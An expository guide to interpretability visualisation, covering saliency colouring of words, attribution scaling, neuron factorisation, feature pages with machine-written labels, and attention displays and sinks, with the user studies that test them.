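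Reda and colleagues explain that a rainbow scale divides a smooth surface into bands of red, green and blue, which work rather like the bins of a histogram. The bands help readers compare whole distributions but can make small details harder to see. This is a strong objection to any universal ranking of colour scales, but a weaker argument for abandoning experiments, since researchers needed experiments to discover the reversal. Reda and colleagues would replace experiments with computer models of human vision that take the finished image as input. So far they have used one such model to reproduce people's judgements of correlation in scatterplots, which is a very different task from reading a sentence with shaded words.

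The old ranking is still a sensible default when the reader has to compare two particular scores. It is much less reliable when the reader has to recognise a pattern among thousands of coloured cells. In that case, the maker should try more than one scale on the actual data, ideally on examples where the right answer is already known.

### Coloured words and bars

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested how people read attribution scores on words. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences each. Each word had a red background whose strength supposedly showed the word's importance to a sentiment classifier. Workers rated how important one word per sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

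The scores were in fact random, which was a good choice because it made long words no more likely than short ones to have a strong colour. If people rated long words differently from short ones at the same strength of colour, the difference came from the readers and the display. This conclusion doesn't depend on how good any attribution method is as evidence about a model.

Strength of colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so the display mostly worked. But at the same colour, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Ratings were also lower in longer sentences and rose over the course of the experiment. Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings too, apparently because people confused a word's importance to the model with the importance it would have had to them.

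The size of the coloured patch may help explain the effect of word length. Suppose "bad" and "disappointment" have the same score. Schuff and colleagues used a font in which every letter has the same width, so the patch behind the longer word has nearly five times the area. People tend to underestimate large areas, but not by enough to cancel this difference. In one formula from *CSE442 Perception*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, apparent area grows as the actual area to the power 0.87, so the larger patch would still look about 3.8 times as big. But area can't be the full explanation, because the ratings fell again after eight letters.

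Workers also gave a word a lower rating when many other words in its sentence had deeper colours, even if its own colour was unchanged. One worker gave "Best" a 2 because the other words were in deeper shades of red. Schuff and colleagues conclude that people compare the colours with each other and have no fixed idea of what full red looks like.

They then repeated the study in German with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking model. The effects of colour, word length, sentence length and time appeared again, but the effect of rank did not. The curve for word length levelled off at around 15 letters instead of falling after eight, which may reflect the longer words of German. Capitalisation, grammatical role and position in the sentence had effects in German but not in English.

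The last of the three studies compared displays. It had 60 new participants and 9,000 ratings, and the scores came from a real sentiment model. Schuff and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients, a method that adds up each word's gradients as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the actual text. Everyone saw 50 sentences in each of three displays:

- ordinary coloured text;
- coloured text with its colours adjusted to cancel the errors that the English study predicted;
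- one bar per word, drawn apart from the text, in a space whose bottom meant 0 and whose top meant 1.

With bars, word length had practically no effect on ratings. Rank still affected them, which surprised Schuff and colleagues, who had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to give people something to measure against. Bars also led to lower ratings overall, but ratings rose with the scores in much the same way as with ordinary coloured text. The adjusted colours stopped ratings from drifting over time but introduced a new distortion that depended on word length.

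Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, repeated the coloured-text study on English sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed responses from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values, which measure a word's contribution relative to an average case. The effect of word length appeared in both groups, as it had in the earlier paper. The effect of rank was not significant for random scores, so the evidence for it across the two papers is mixed. The same two researchers led both papers, so the replication is not independent.

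Jacovi and colleagues mainly studied how neighbouring words affect each other, for example whether a strong colour on "New" makes "York" look more important. With random scores, people's ratings of a word tended to move towards the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, at least when the rated word had a medium colour. Unrelated neighbours on either side moved ratings away from their own importance. With SHAP values the pattern was different, and words on the right within a phrase could move ratings in either direction. Neighbours evidently matter, but their effects are too inconsistent to support a formula for correcting the colours. Where two words form a unit, it may be better to show one score for the phrase.

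Form also matters outside coloured text. Wu cites *Interfaces for Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Mucha, Robert and colleagues, 2021), which found significant differences between drawings of LIME explanations. Participants did an estimation task online, and the study used an approach from decision theory to measure how a design affects decisions. It was a proof of concept for the method, and its result is more a reason to test a design than to pick a certain one. Asking people which design they like is no substitute for testing it. *AI Explainability*, which describes an eye-tracking experiment on similar explanations, reports that preferences depended strongly on the person and that users did not necessarily favour simple forms.

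Wu recommends bars for exact values, and the experiments support this. Bars on a common baseline use the channel that people read most accurately, and they remove the one bias found in every test of coloured text. The experiments also support using colour to give a rough idea of importance, because stronger colours reliably led to higher ratings. They don't show that colour is better or faster than bars for this purpose. Schuff and colleagues asked for considered ratings of single words and didn't test whether people could find the most important word at a glance. The best argument for colour is that readers can see the scores without looking away from the sentence.

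A maker who wants that convenience could put a small coloured square of fixed size under each word, so that every score has the same coloured area. This idea follows from the explanation by area, but it needs testing, as does the simpler option of a short framed bar under each word.

### Setting the scale

A program that colours words has to convert each score into a strength of colour. The usual method divides by a maximum:

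saturation = score / maximum

Many programs would set a word's saturation by dividing its score by the highest score in the sentence on display. If a word scores 0.2 and that is the highest score in its sentence, its saturation is 0.2/0.2 = 1, the strongest red available. If the highest score in the sentence is 0.8, the saturation is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, a pale pink. The same score looks four times as strong in the first sentence as in the second, and readers can't tell from the colours that the scores are equal.

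The remedy is to scale all the sentences that the reader might compare by the same maximum, and to print that maximum in the legend. Jacovi and colleagues did this with their SHAP values. They divided every value by the largest in the whole dataset, 0.405, so a score of 0.2 always got a saturation of about 0.49. Some sentences then look almost blank, which is correct if no word in them had much influence. Scaling each sentence separately is acceptable when the reader will see only one sentence and wants to rank its words by influence, but the caption should then include a warning against comparing it with other sentences. Bar charts that the reader might compare also need the same axis.

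Scores from two attribution methods generally can't share a scale, because 0.2 from the gradient method isn't comparable with 0.2 from LIME. Anyone who shows them side by side should give each method its own legend and encourage readers to compare only how the methods rank the words.

**Signed scores.** Attributions are often negative, when a word counts against the prediction. The sign is nominal and the size is quantitative, so they can have separate channels, with hue for the sign and saturation for the size:

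saturation = |score| / largest |score| in the whole set

Positive and negative scores need the same divisor. If the scores run from −0.1 to 0.8 and the program scales each sign separately, a word at −0.1 gets as strong a colour as a word at 0.8. Mapping the whole range onto one hue is worse. With scores from −0.2 to 0.8, a word that contributed nothing would get a saturation of 0.2, and only the word that counted most against the prediction would be white. Bars make the sign easier to see, because positive scores can go above the baseline and negative ones below.

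Bars have to start at zero. If the axis starts at 0.1, a score of 0.3 gets a bar twice as long as a score of 0.2. In coloured text, Schuff and colleagues found that people seem to put very light colours in a separate category from no colour, though the scores are almost the same. One participant rated a symbol 1 because it had "no color code around it at all". White should therefore mean a score of zero, or one below a threshold given in the legend. Tokens without a score, for instance because the method skipped them, need their own mark, such as grey hatching.

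**Outliers.** Suppose three words have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and a fourth has 4.0. Dividing every score by 4.0 gives the first three words saturations of 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, and most readers would see one red word in a white sentence. The maker can instead set a ceiling of 0.4, which gives them 25, 50 and 100 per cent. The fourth word also gets full red, so it needs an outline and its score printed, or readers will think it equal to the third. The ceiling should be the same for the whole set and come from a rule chosen in advance, such as the 99th percentile of all scores. Otherwise the maker can easily keep adjusting the ceiling until the picture shows what they hoped to see.

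Red and green are a common but poor choice for signed scores, because many colour-blind people have trouble telling them apart. Blue and orange are safer. On a fair scale, though, +0.4 and −0.4 have equally strong colours, so they may look the same in a black-and-white print. The sign therefore needs a second cue that doesn't depend on hue, such as an underline for negative words or the direction of a bar. Words also have to stay readable on the darkest background, since it marks the most important ones.

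The rules for outliers and colour-blind readers are based on reasoning alone. The rule for a fixed scale has some experimental support, since readers who judge colours against each other can't notice that the scale has changed. Fixing the scale makes comparison between sentences valid, but readers may still judge a word by the colours around it. If the exact score matters, printing the number is the surest remedy.

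## Showing activations and learned features

The simplest picture of activations is a heatmap, a grid in which the shade of each cell represents one activation. Like coloured words, a heatmap needs a fixed scale. Its bigger problem is size, because even the four tokens of "Data visualization empowers" would need more cells than anyone could read. Researchers have several ways to show less, each suited to a different question.

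| Display | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of raw activations | Do these inputs produce similar patterns? | What any neuron responds to |
| Groups of neurons found by factorisation | Which neurons fire together in this text, and where? | Whether the group means the same in other texts |
| Strongest examples from a dataset | What excites this unit most? | What it does the rest of the time |
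| Image optimised to excite a unit | What would excite the unit even more than a photograph? | Whether photographs excite it for the same reason |
| Feature page | When, and how strongly, does this feature fire? | Whether the network's answer depends on it |
| Machine-written label | Which features are worth opening? | Whether the words fit the weaker firings |

### Comparing inputs in a heatmap

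Heatmaps are most useful for comparing rows. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool developed with engineers at Facebook. In its heatmaps, each column is a neuron, each row is an input or a group of inputs, and darker grey means a stronger activation. In one example, a network sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, but it mistakes many questions that need a number, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", for requests for a description. The user adds rows for two questions that the network got right and two that it got wrong, and the rows look very different. The user suspects that the words "What is" are the cause and adds a row for all the questions that begin with them. This row shows no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned to tell these questions apart.

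A scattered row is weak evidence that the network fails to separate number questions from description questions. If each type activated a different set of neurons, a single row for both would also look scattered, even though the network separated them perfectly. A separate row for each type would show whether this is happening. The order of the columns can also mislead readers. Neuron numbers are arbitrary labels, so a dark block may appear only because some neurons happen to be next to each other. Sorting the columns by the difference between two rows makes the comparison easier, as long as every heatmap being compared uses the same order.

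A heatmap still doesn't show what any one neuron responds to. *NMF*, a documentation page for the language model analysis library Ecco, explains that inspecting neurons one at a time often teaches little, because they fire rarely, many duplicate each other, and there are too many of them.

### Grouping neurons that fire together

The *Ecco* library (Alammar, 2021) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, *A* ≈ *W H*, to reduce the number of things to look at. For text, each row of *A* is a token and each column is a neuron. Olah and colleagues used the same method to group the channels that one photograph activates.

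Suppose the text is "I saw him", and the network has four neurons, which the algorithm is to sort into two groups:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Amount of group 1 | Amount of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| him | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron columns are *A* and the two columns of amounts are *W*. The rows of *H* are the groups, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3). For "him", twice group 1 plus once group 2 gives (4, 2, 1, 3), which matches the activations in the table exactly. Real activations never fit exactly, so the algorithm finds the closest match. The reader looks only at the amounts, sees that group 1 fires on "I" and "him" but not on "saw", and may conclude that it represents pronouns.

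Alammar illustrates the method by reducing 18,432 neurons to ten groups, called factors. In a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, one factor in the first layer seemed to respond to pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that some neurons respond to position. Ecco draws a small line chart of each factor across the text. When the user points at a line, Ecco colours the words for that factor alone. This is sensible because Wu warns that more than five colours at once usually overwhelm readers.

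Wu also shows the factors of DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, on a piece of XML, a format that marks up data with tags in angle brackets. Separate factors correspond to the line breaks, the indentation, the tag names and the text between tags. The example is convincing because the parts of XML have fixed definitions, so anyone can check the factors against them. Ordinary prose has no such definitions, and Wu warns that people usually end up "forcing" meanings onto factors. The user also chooses the number of factors, so it's worth running the method with several numbers and distrusting any factor that appears with only one of them.

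Ecco's method has two other limits. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it can't handle negative activations, and the preprocessing that removes them may distort the data. It also computes its factors from a single text. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) addresses both limits. Its method lets neurons have negative weights within a group, requires only the amounts to be non-negative, and factorises activations from a large collection of text into 100 to 400 groups.

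The researchers tested the groups by having GPT-4o-mini describe each one from the texts that activated it most, then write five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the groups responded more strongly to the fitting sentences. The groups did about as well on this test as published sparse autoencoders, and were better at pushing the studied model's output towards a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons are still scarce. For now, factorisation is most attractive for a model that has no published sparse autoencoder.

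### Why the strongest examples mislead

To interpret a unit, whether a neuron, a group or a feature, people usually run a dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate it most. These examples are easy to collect and read but, like the image patches in Summit, they are not a random sample. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens and the page shows the top 20, the reader sees only the strongest 0.2 per cent of the firings, which are also the least typical.

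Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change completely with the choice of dataset. BERT is a 2018 language model whose last layer can summarise a sentence in 768 numbers, each of which the researchers treated as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about somebody taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

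Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether this was common. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for real neurons, but also in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in the same space. For sentences drawn at random, the figure was 14 per cent. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore no evidence that the network uses that particular neuron to represent it. (Untrained networks offer another control.)

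The geometry of BERT's activation space partly explains this. Sentences that lie close together in the space tend to have similar meanings, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a topic. In another dataset, different sentences lie furthest along that direction, so a different topic appears.

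Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Another remedy is to sample across activation strengths. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking feature labels, sorts each feature's examples by strength, divides them into quarters and draws five from each. These 20 examples take no more space than the top 20 but are far more representative. They still allow only modest conclusions. Even if all five examples from the weakest quarter fit a description, up to about 45 per cent of that quarter could be exceptions, by the formula used earlier for photographs of hands.

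Someone who samples in this way can divide either the firings into equal quarters or the range of strengths into equal bands. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 firings have a strength below 10, 900 lie between 10 and 20, 90 between 20 and 30, and 10 between 30 and 40. Drawing five examples from each quarter gives about 18 with strengths below 10. Drawing five from each band gives only five, and the ten strongest firings get as much space as the 9,000 weakest. Quarters are better for finding out how often a description holds, and bands are better for seeing whether the meaning changes as the feature fires more strongly. Bands also give more space to strong firings, which matter more individually because a feature contributes to the rebuilt activations in proportion to its strength. The page should state which method it uses, and all the excerpts should share one colour scale.

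### Images optimised to excite a unit

For image networks, researchers also generate pictures that activate a unit. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, under constraints that keep the result from looking like static. Such an image might isolate the cause of a response. For example, photographs that show a dog's eye usually show its face too, but an optimised image could contain only eyes.

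Two experiments on InceptionV1 tested whether people learn more from optimised images than from photographs. In the first, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that excited a channel strongly and others that excited it very little, then asked which of two new photographs would excite the channel. People were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Experts did no better than novices, and photographs were still more helpful for channels that researchers had picked because their optimised images looked clear.

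Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, used a task closer to the supposed strength of optimised images. They took a photograph that excited a unit, covered a different square of it in each of two copies, and asked 323 online workers which copy would excite the unit more. Accuracy was about 67 per cent with optimised images, 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other reference images, and 60 per cent with no reference images. If optimised images isolated what causes a unit to respond, they should have improved accuracy more than the other reference images did, but the results were about the same.

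In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later showed a flaw in the task with two new photographs. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one network and 54 per cent for another, apparently by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. This makes accuracies hard to compare between networks. But the flaw can't explain why photographs did better in Borowski and colleagues' work, because photographs also did better, by 73 to 65 per cent, when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

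Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether optimised images can be relied on. They built a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an image being optimised, and changes a unit's behaviour to match. With this circuit, optimising an image for a unit that responds to feathers in photographs can produce a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

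That result depends on tampering with the network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one. They compared, layer by layer, the activations for photographs of a class with those for the optimised image of the same class. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. The optimised image therefore activates the unit largely through different processing than photographs do.

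Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least doesn't guarantee anything about its response to other inputs. Two units could have the same optimised image of a dog, while one fires on almost every photograph of a dog and the other on none. The same limit applies to the dataset examples that activate a unit most. The images can still be useful, as the 82 per cent accuracy shows. Geirhos and colleagues advise using them to form hypotheses and not to confirm them, which fits both results.

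These experiments on single channels are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have largely moved to the features of sparse autoencoders, and if they show an optimised image at all, it is one item among several. Colin and colleagues used a panel with one optimised image, nine photographs and a heatmap over each photograph of where the feature fires. They also replaced the choice between two photographs with the harder tasks of clicking where the feature would fire in a new photograph and describing the feature in words.

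The study covered answers from 377 people about six networks. Scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model that Meta trained without labels, but those features scored lowest for clicking and for agreement between descriptions. Readers may therefore feel confident about a panel even when it has misled them.

### What a feature page contains

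The feature page is now the standard display for language models. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind Neuronpedia's pages for Google's Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia ran 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each through the models and stored every feature's activation on every token. The excerpts total about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that fires 10,000 times is active on roughly one token in 470. A typical page has four parts.

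**Highlighted texts** show where the feature fires, with a deeper background colour where the activation is stronger. They are the main evidence, and all the cautions about examples apply to them.

**A histogram of activation strengths** shows how many firings occur at each strength. Readers can use it to see whether the highlighted excerpts come from the bulk of the firings or from a thin tail. Marking each excerpt on the histogram would make this easier.

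**Promoted tokens** are those that the feature would make more likely as the next token. To find them, the program multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into scores for the vocabulary:

score of token *t* = *u*ₜ · *d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction, a column of *W*_dec, and *u*ₜ is the matrix's row for token *t*. Pages list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Like the logit lens, the calculation leaves out every layer between the feature and the output. It is a reasonable guide for a feature near the end of the network, but later layers may use an early feature for something quite different. Promoted tokens show a possible effect of the feature on the output, while highlighted texts show what activates it, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

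**The label** is a short description such as "references to plants and plant-related topics". People read it first, and often read nothing else, because search results and maps of many features usually show only the label.

### How a machine writes and scores a label

Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to describe them all, so a program gives a language model some excerpts that activate a feature and asks for the pattern they share. Naseem's survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), describes this approach as scalable but hard to validate. For the Gemma 2 pages, GPT-4o-mini was given the strongest examples, so its labels have the same bias. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports no equivalent for images and relies on image datasets already labelled with attributes.

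Other programs then score the label. Kim and colleagues use three scores, each from 0 to 1, with 0.5 expected from guessing:

- For the fuzz score, a language model reads the label and excerpts in which the feature fires. Some have marks on the tokens that excited the feature, others on random tokens, and the model has to tell them apart.
- For the detection score, the model reads the label and unmarked excerpts, and has to say in which of them the feature fires.
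- For the embedding score, a program converts the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The score is the chance that an excerpt with a firing is closer to the label than one without.

The scores are more useful separately than as an average. A high detection score with a low fuzz score suggests that the label captures the topic but not the words that set off the feature. For example, a feature that fires only on currency signs but is labelled "finance" would probably get these scores.

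Kim and colleagues applied these methods to all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for one layer of Gemma-2-9b. They obtained three labels for each feature from three language models. Three interpretability researchers each judged the results for about 100 features by hand, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. Only 45 to 51 per cent of the features had labels that fitted. The main problem, at 43 to 46 per cent, was that the feature fired on texts with no common pattern, which a better label can't fix.

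These percentages are rough. When Kim and colleagues compared the classifications with a reference set, the researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 out of 1, but the program's extensions scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is not an independent standard, because one of the paper's authors made it with help from a language model. The researchers also didn't judge a random sample, because the tool was designed to send them many difficult cases. Judging a random sample of 300 features by hand would have estimated the share of good labels to within about 6 percentage points, apart from errors of judgement.

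The study gives firmer evidence against trusting scores alone. Kim and colleagues tried a rule that classified features by their scores and other automatic measures. Of the features that had no common pattern, it classified 58 per cent as well explained. Its threshold was an average score of 0.35, which is worse than guessing, so a stricter rule might do better. But a page that shows a label without its scores, or an average without the separate scores, gives readers little chance to notice the problem.

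Some failures are not visible on a single feature's page. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", for which the autoencoder had a separate feature. Each page looked sensible alone, but a researcher who relied on the "sta" feature to find such words would have missed "state", one of the most common. Showing the features with the most similar directions beside each page would help to expose such gaps.

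### Letting readers test a label

ConceptViz includes a chart for finding texts that don't fit a feature's label. Li, Wen and colleagues rank the feature's excerpts by activation strength and by similarity to the label, then plot one rank against the other. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. An excerpt that activates the feature strongly but has little similarity to the label points to something the label omits. The label may be too broad if excerpts very similar to it activate the feature only weakly.

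An excerpt that used "plant" to mean a factory strongly activated the feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", despite having little similarity to the label. The feature evidently responds to the word "plant" as well as to the botanical subject, but the label mentions only the subject. The chart relies on another model to measure similarity, so an odd point is a reason to read the excerpt but doesn't by itself prove that the label is bad. Twelve students who used ConceptViz rated its page of feature details 4.42 out of 5 for helping them understand a feature's meaning, but the study didn't measure whether they understood it correctly.

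The order in which people see labels and excerpts also matters. One of the three researchers in the study by Kim and colleagues read a summary of the machine-written labels before the excerpts. For a feature summarised as "missing", this researcher searched the excerpts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, then reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", and went on to reverse two other judgements. The other two researchers read the excerpts first and showed no such effect. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but hiding the label until the reader has looked at the excerpts adds just one click.

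Readers should also be able to enter their own text, because no fixed set of excerpts can cover every question. In ConceptViz, a user tested a feature that seemed to represent heroes. It fired on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, which suggested that "characters from entertainment franchises" would be a better label.

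## Showing attention

An attention weight belongs to a pair of tokens, the one that takes information and the one that supplies it. This makes attention easy to draw, and tempting to read as an account of why the network gave its answer. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* in one head is

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*n*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*n*)

Here *q*ᵢ is the query of token *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key of token *j*, and *n* is the number of entries in each, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The sum runs over every token that *i* can attend to. Suppose "powers" has scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1 for "Data", "visualization", "em" and itself. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 13.83, so the weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20.

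A head's attention weights form a matrix. Each row shows how one token's attention is divided among the tokens it draws information from, so the row adds up to 1. Columns have no fixed total, because each later token can give the same word a large weight or almost none. Some plots swap rows and columns, so the caption has to state which way to read them.

In GPT-2, the length of a row also affects its weights. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens gives weights of 1 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 0.01 in the hundredth, so its heatmap is dark at the top and pale at the bottom. Multiplying each weight by the number of tokens available in its row removes this effect. A value of 1 then means that a token receives an equal share of the attention.

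### Four displays and their limits

A heatmap of the matrix is good for seeing a head's overall pattern. A dark diagonal just below the main one means each token attends to the one before it, and a dark vertical stripe means nearly all tokens attend to the same token.

Lines between words are better for following a single word. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, which prints the text in two columns and joins each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. In one GPT-2 head, after "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the word "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

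BertViz also has a grid of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which helps users find heads to examine more closely. Someone studying how BERT compares two sentences can look for cross-hatched thumbnails, which belong to heads that link one sentence to the other.

The last option is to mark the text itself. In his slides, Wu lists font size, colour and overlaid shapes among the possibilities, and cites a 2019 notebook on this design space by Denis Parra and colleagues. Marks keep the text readable, but they can show only one row of the matrix at a time, or a summary of several. Changing the font size also moves the words, which makes it hard to compare two heads on the same passage.

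The BertViz documentation describes the tool as designed for shorter inputs but doesn't specify a maximum length. The table therefore gives estimates for a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, assuming that a readable label must be at least 16 pixels high and a recognisable thumbnail at least 40 by 40 pixels.

| Display | Best task | Longest text | Most heads at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix heatmap | Seeing the pattern of a whole head | 67 tokens with labels, about 1,000 without | One, or a few side by side |
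| Lines between words | Following one word's links | About 20 tokens with every line drawn, 67 with two lines per token | Five, in different colours |
| Grid of all heads | Finding a head worth opening | About 90 tokens with 144 heads | About 1,300 |
| Marks on the text | Reading one token's row in context | About 500 words without scrolling | One |

Lines are the first to become crowded as the input grows. A GPT-2 head has 210 weights on 20 tokens but 2,278 on 67. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *AttentionViz* with image transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The smaller of their two inputs had 50 tokens, or 2,500 weights per head, and drawing them all often gave "overcrowded, inscrutable results". They let users show either the strongest connection from each patch or all connections above 0.1. Because the weights from each token add up to 1, the second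 option leaves at most nine lines from each token. They still preferred lines to heatmaps for longer sentences.

The number of heads limits a grid, because they all have to share the screen. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, GPT-2 small's 144 heads get 160 by 90 pixels each. The 7,808 heads of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would get 15 by 17 pixels each, about the size of a letter. Vig's printed example of the grid shows only 24 of BERT's 144 heads.

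For long texts, it is best to find the interesting tokens before drawing any links. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the AI company Anthropic that colours each token by the largest weight in its row. The user scans for strong colours and points at a token to see where it attends. At 100,000 tokens, a full matrix would have about 5 billion weights, while this summary has one number per token.

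### Why averaging heads misleads

To get one picture from many heads, programs often average their weights. Suppose two heads process the same four words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Head B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

If one attention head attends to the first word and another to the third, their average shows attention split between the two words, which neither head does. Two heads that each split their attention between those words could produce the same average. Averaging can also hide a strong link. If one of 12 heads gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.02 each, the average is 0.09.

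Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, averaged attention across the heads of a network's last layer to get one score per word. Five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by study type, with the scores shown as background colour, text brightness, bars under the words, or not at all. The experts found the highlighted words not very helpful, with ratings peaking at around 3 out of 5, while their ratings of the model's stated probability averaged above 4. Bars did worst, averaging 1.75 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for background colour.

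This is a reason not to assume that people will prefer the most accurate channel, although five people's tastes may not be typical. The study is weaker evidence about attention, because the experts never saw what any single head did. A better summary would show a few heads separately, or show each word's largest weight and name the head it came from. The maker should choose those heads in advance, because among 144 heads, nearly every word will have a large weight in at least one.

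### Weights and the vectors they multiply

An attention weight is only one factor in what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token *i* as

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for token *j*, and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is its value vector after the head's final matrix multiplication. If a token has a weight of 0.8 but its vector has a length of only 0.05, it contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, ten times as much. A picture of the weights would make the first token look four times as important as the second.

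Kobayashi and colleagues therefore propose showing ‖*α*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)‖, the length of the weighted vector. Any of the four displays can show this length, but the rows no longer add up to 1, so the legend needs a new scale. The method also offers a sounder way to combine a layer's heads, by adding up their weighted vectors for each token and measuring the length of the sum.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the idea using BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads give large attention weights to the separator, a marker at the end of each passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its actual contribution was small. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the weights are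 less systematically misleading there, though the vectors' lengths still typically varied by about 22 per cent around the mean.

The researchers also used attention in a German-to-English translation system to work out which German word each English word came from. Lengths gave more accurate matches than weights. This is better evidence than a difference between two pictures, because the researchers could check the matches against a reference set.

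Length still leaves out direction. If two tokens contribute the vectors (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0), both look important, but they cancel out. A long vector also doesn't show that later layers use the information it carries.

### Attention sinks

The separator is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but carries little information. In many language models, the sink is the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads in widely used models.

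A common explanation for heavy attention to the first token is that the formula makes each row add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it a high score, while its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. The head can therefore give the first token most of the weight and add almost nothing to the output.

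Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attending to the first token prevents over-mixing. Every attention step blends information from several tokens, and too much blending over many layers would make the tokens hard to tell apart. On this view, a dark first column often means that a head is doing little, though most readers would assume the opposite.

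Barbero and colleagues found that context length also affects sinks. In the 2024 experiments, a measure of first-token sinks tended to fall as texts grew longer, so a pattern seen in a six-word sentence may be weaker in a long document.

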